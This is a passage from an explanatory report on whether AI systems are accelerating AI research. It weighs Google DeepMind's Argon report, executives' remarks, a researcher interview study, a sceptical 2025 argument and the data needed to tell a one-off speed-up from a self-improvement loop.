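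A doubled pace is still far from an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, because three years of progress would take eighteen months rather than three months.

### Google DeepMind's report and its chief's later remark

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model and said it had found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. It surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month until April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, a 30% increase in the rate that is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

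This conflicts with METR's finding less than it seems. An increase of 30% is the low end of what METR thought possible at Anthropic, and failing to detect an acceleration in a few months of noisy scores doesn't rule out a larger one. The two companies may also actually differ, since Google DeepMind delegated only about an eighth of its code changes, but that figure and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they don't show which company had automated more.

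Google's leaders made stronger claims. In the week of the Argon release, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to make the next Gemini and that the company was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had sped up its model development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, adds that he credited recursive self-improvement with the recent leap in what the models can do.

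Both the report and the remark could be accurate. The report's data on delegated work ended in September, and Google has since released more models. "Recursive self-improvement" can also mean any help AI gives in building AI, including help too small to show in an index. But Kavukcuoglu's remark, though more recent, is weaker evidence than the report, because he was speaking to a financial newspaper about a company that expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure, and investors had begun to ask about the return.

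### What researchers expected a year earlier

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of these figures existed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and which risks and rules mattered.

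Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, from tools that speed up programming, to agents that handle parts of a project, to systems that run whole research cycles. They disagreed about what would follow and when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

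The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who had thought about the subject were more likely to accept. They found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven through published work on topics such as recursive self-improvement. The count of 20 out of 25 is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. The gap between academics and company staff is also hard to interpret, because company staff see unreleased systems but have careers, and often shares, that depend on AI's success.

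Of the study's 20 participants with a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend. The usual reasons given for secrecy were competition and the shortage of chips, since a company that rents out its best model has less computing power left for its own research. Anthropic's three unreleased models have since fit the first group's expectation, at least for a time. By October 2026, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were telling the consultancy Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement would begin within three to twelve months unless governments intervened.

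### The sceptical reading of 2025

At the end of November 2025, El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that there was still no sign of an intelligence explosion sixty years after Good's paper. No system had improved itself in a sustained way without people, progress showed no inflection point, and each gain took more resources than the last.

Later measurements have superseded El Louadi's claim about the inflection point, at least for Anthropic. The claim was weak from the start because he used a known scaling law to calculate expected performance from the growth of training compute, rather than plotting measured progress. A line drawn that way stays straight even if AI starts to speed up its own development. Epoch AI, which tracks actual benchmark scores, dates one acceleration to April 2024, well before he wrote.

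His evidence of rising costs has a similar fault. Annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. El Louadi also wrote that every self-improvement experiment levelled off after one or two cycles, which is hard to reconcile with the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains over 80 rounds in the same year.

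Other parts of his case have held up better. He argued that people supply the goals, and in 2026 people at all three companies still set the direction of research. He also wrote that no leading model had proposed and proved a new kind of architecture, and none of the companies' figures shows that one has since. His strictest claim was that no system has kept improving itself in an open-ended way without human help. That is still consistent with Anthropic's finding that none of its research is fully autonomous.

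### A one-off speed-up or the start of a loop

Even if METR is right that the pace doubled and that AI caused most of the change, the loop may not be accelerating. If programming took half of all research time, coding agents that made it almost instant would, by Amdahl's law, roughly double the pace once. The pace would then stay level until AI took over another part of the research. In an accelerating loop, each new model would speed up the work on its successor by more than the previous model did.

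A yearly average can't distinguish these cases. In the table, 1 is the old pace, and the quarterly figures are invented so that every case has the same yearly average.

| Explanation | Pace in the four quarters of the first year | First-year average | Second-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting one-off gain | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Temporary spurt | 2.6, 2.2, 1.8, 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
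| Accelerating loop, up 25% a quarter | 1.4, 1.7, 2.2, 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.9 |

Another recent near-doubling had a different cause. Epoch AI found an acceleration of 90% in April 2024, almost the same size as METR's, at about the time companies began to build reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. *METR Time Horizons* attributes later rapid gains to the same source. It expects them to slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the total. METR's finding on training compute counts against this explanation for Anthropic's latest gains, but the evidence needed to judge how strongly is redacted.

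The estimated speed-up also depends on the date chosen as the end of the old trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, reports a speed-up of 1.86 on Anthropic's index with one date and 4.28 with another. With only a few models a year, one unusually good release can look like a new trend.

Industry totals can also mislead, because their growth can speed up even when no single company's does. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. An index that tracks the best current model can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

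Several kinds of data would help to tell a one-off gain from a loop:

1. The pace over the next year or two, with the comparison dates fixed in advance. A steady factor of two would point to a one-off gain, and a factor of four or five to a loop. Quarterly results would give an earlier sign, but they would be much noisier than the yearly figure, whose interval already runs from 1.5 to 2.8.
2. The speed-up that each generation of models gives to the same researchers on the same kind of work. Successive values of 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0 would suggest a strengthening loop, while 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 would suggest that the easy gains were over.
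3. How companies divide research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers, which Chan and colleagues want them to report. A company can speed up its research by giving agents more chips, but that shows feedback from better software only if each chip also does more. At OpenAI, for example, experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of computing had also grown.
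4. Results on work that is hard to check automatically, such as Epoch AI's staff tasks. If only benchmark scores accelerated, the loop might be improving what the tests measure and little else.

METR saw no major shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms that would stop progress within the next 12 months. But it changed its view of those limits several times as more evidence arrived, and it is not confident in its current view.
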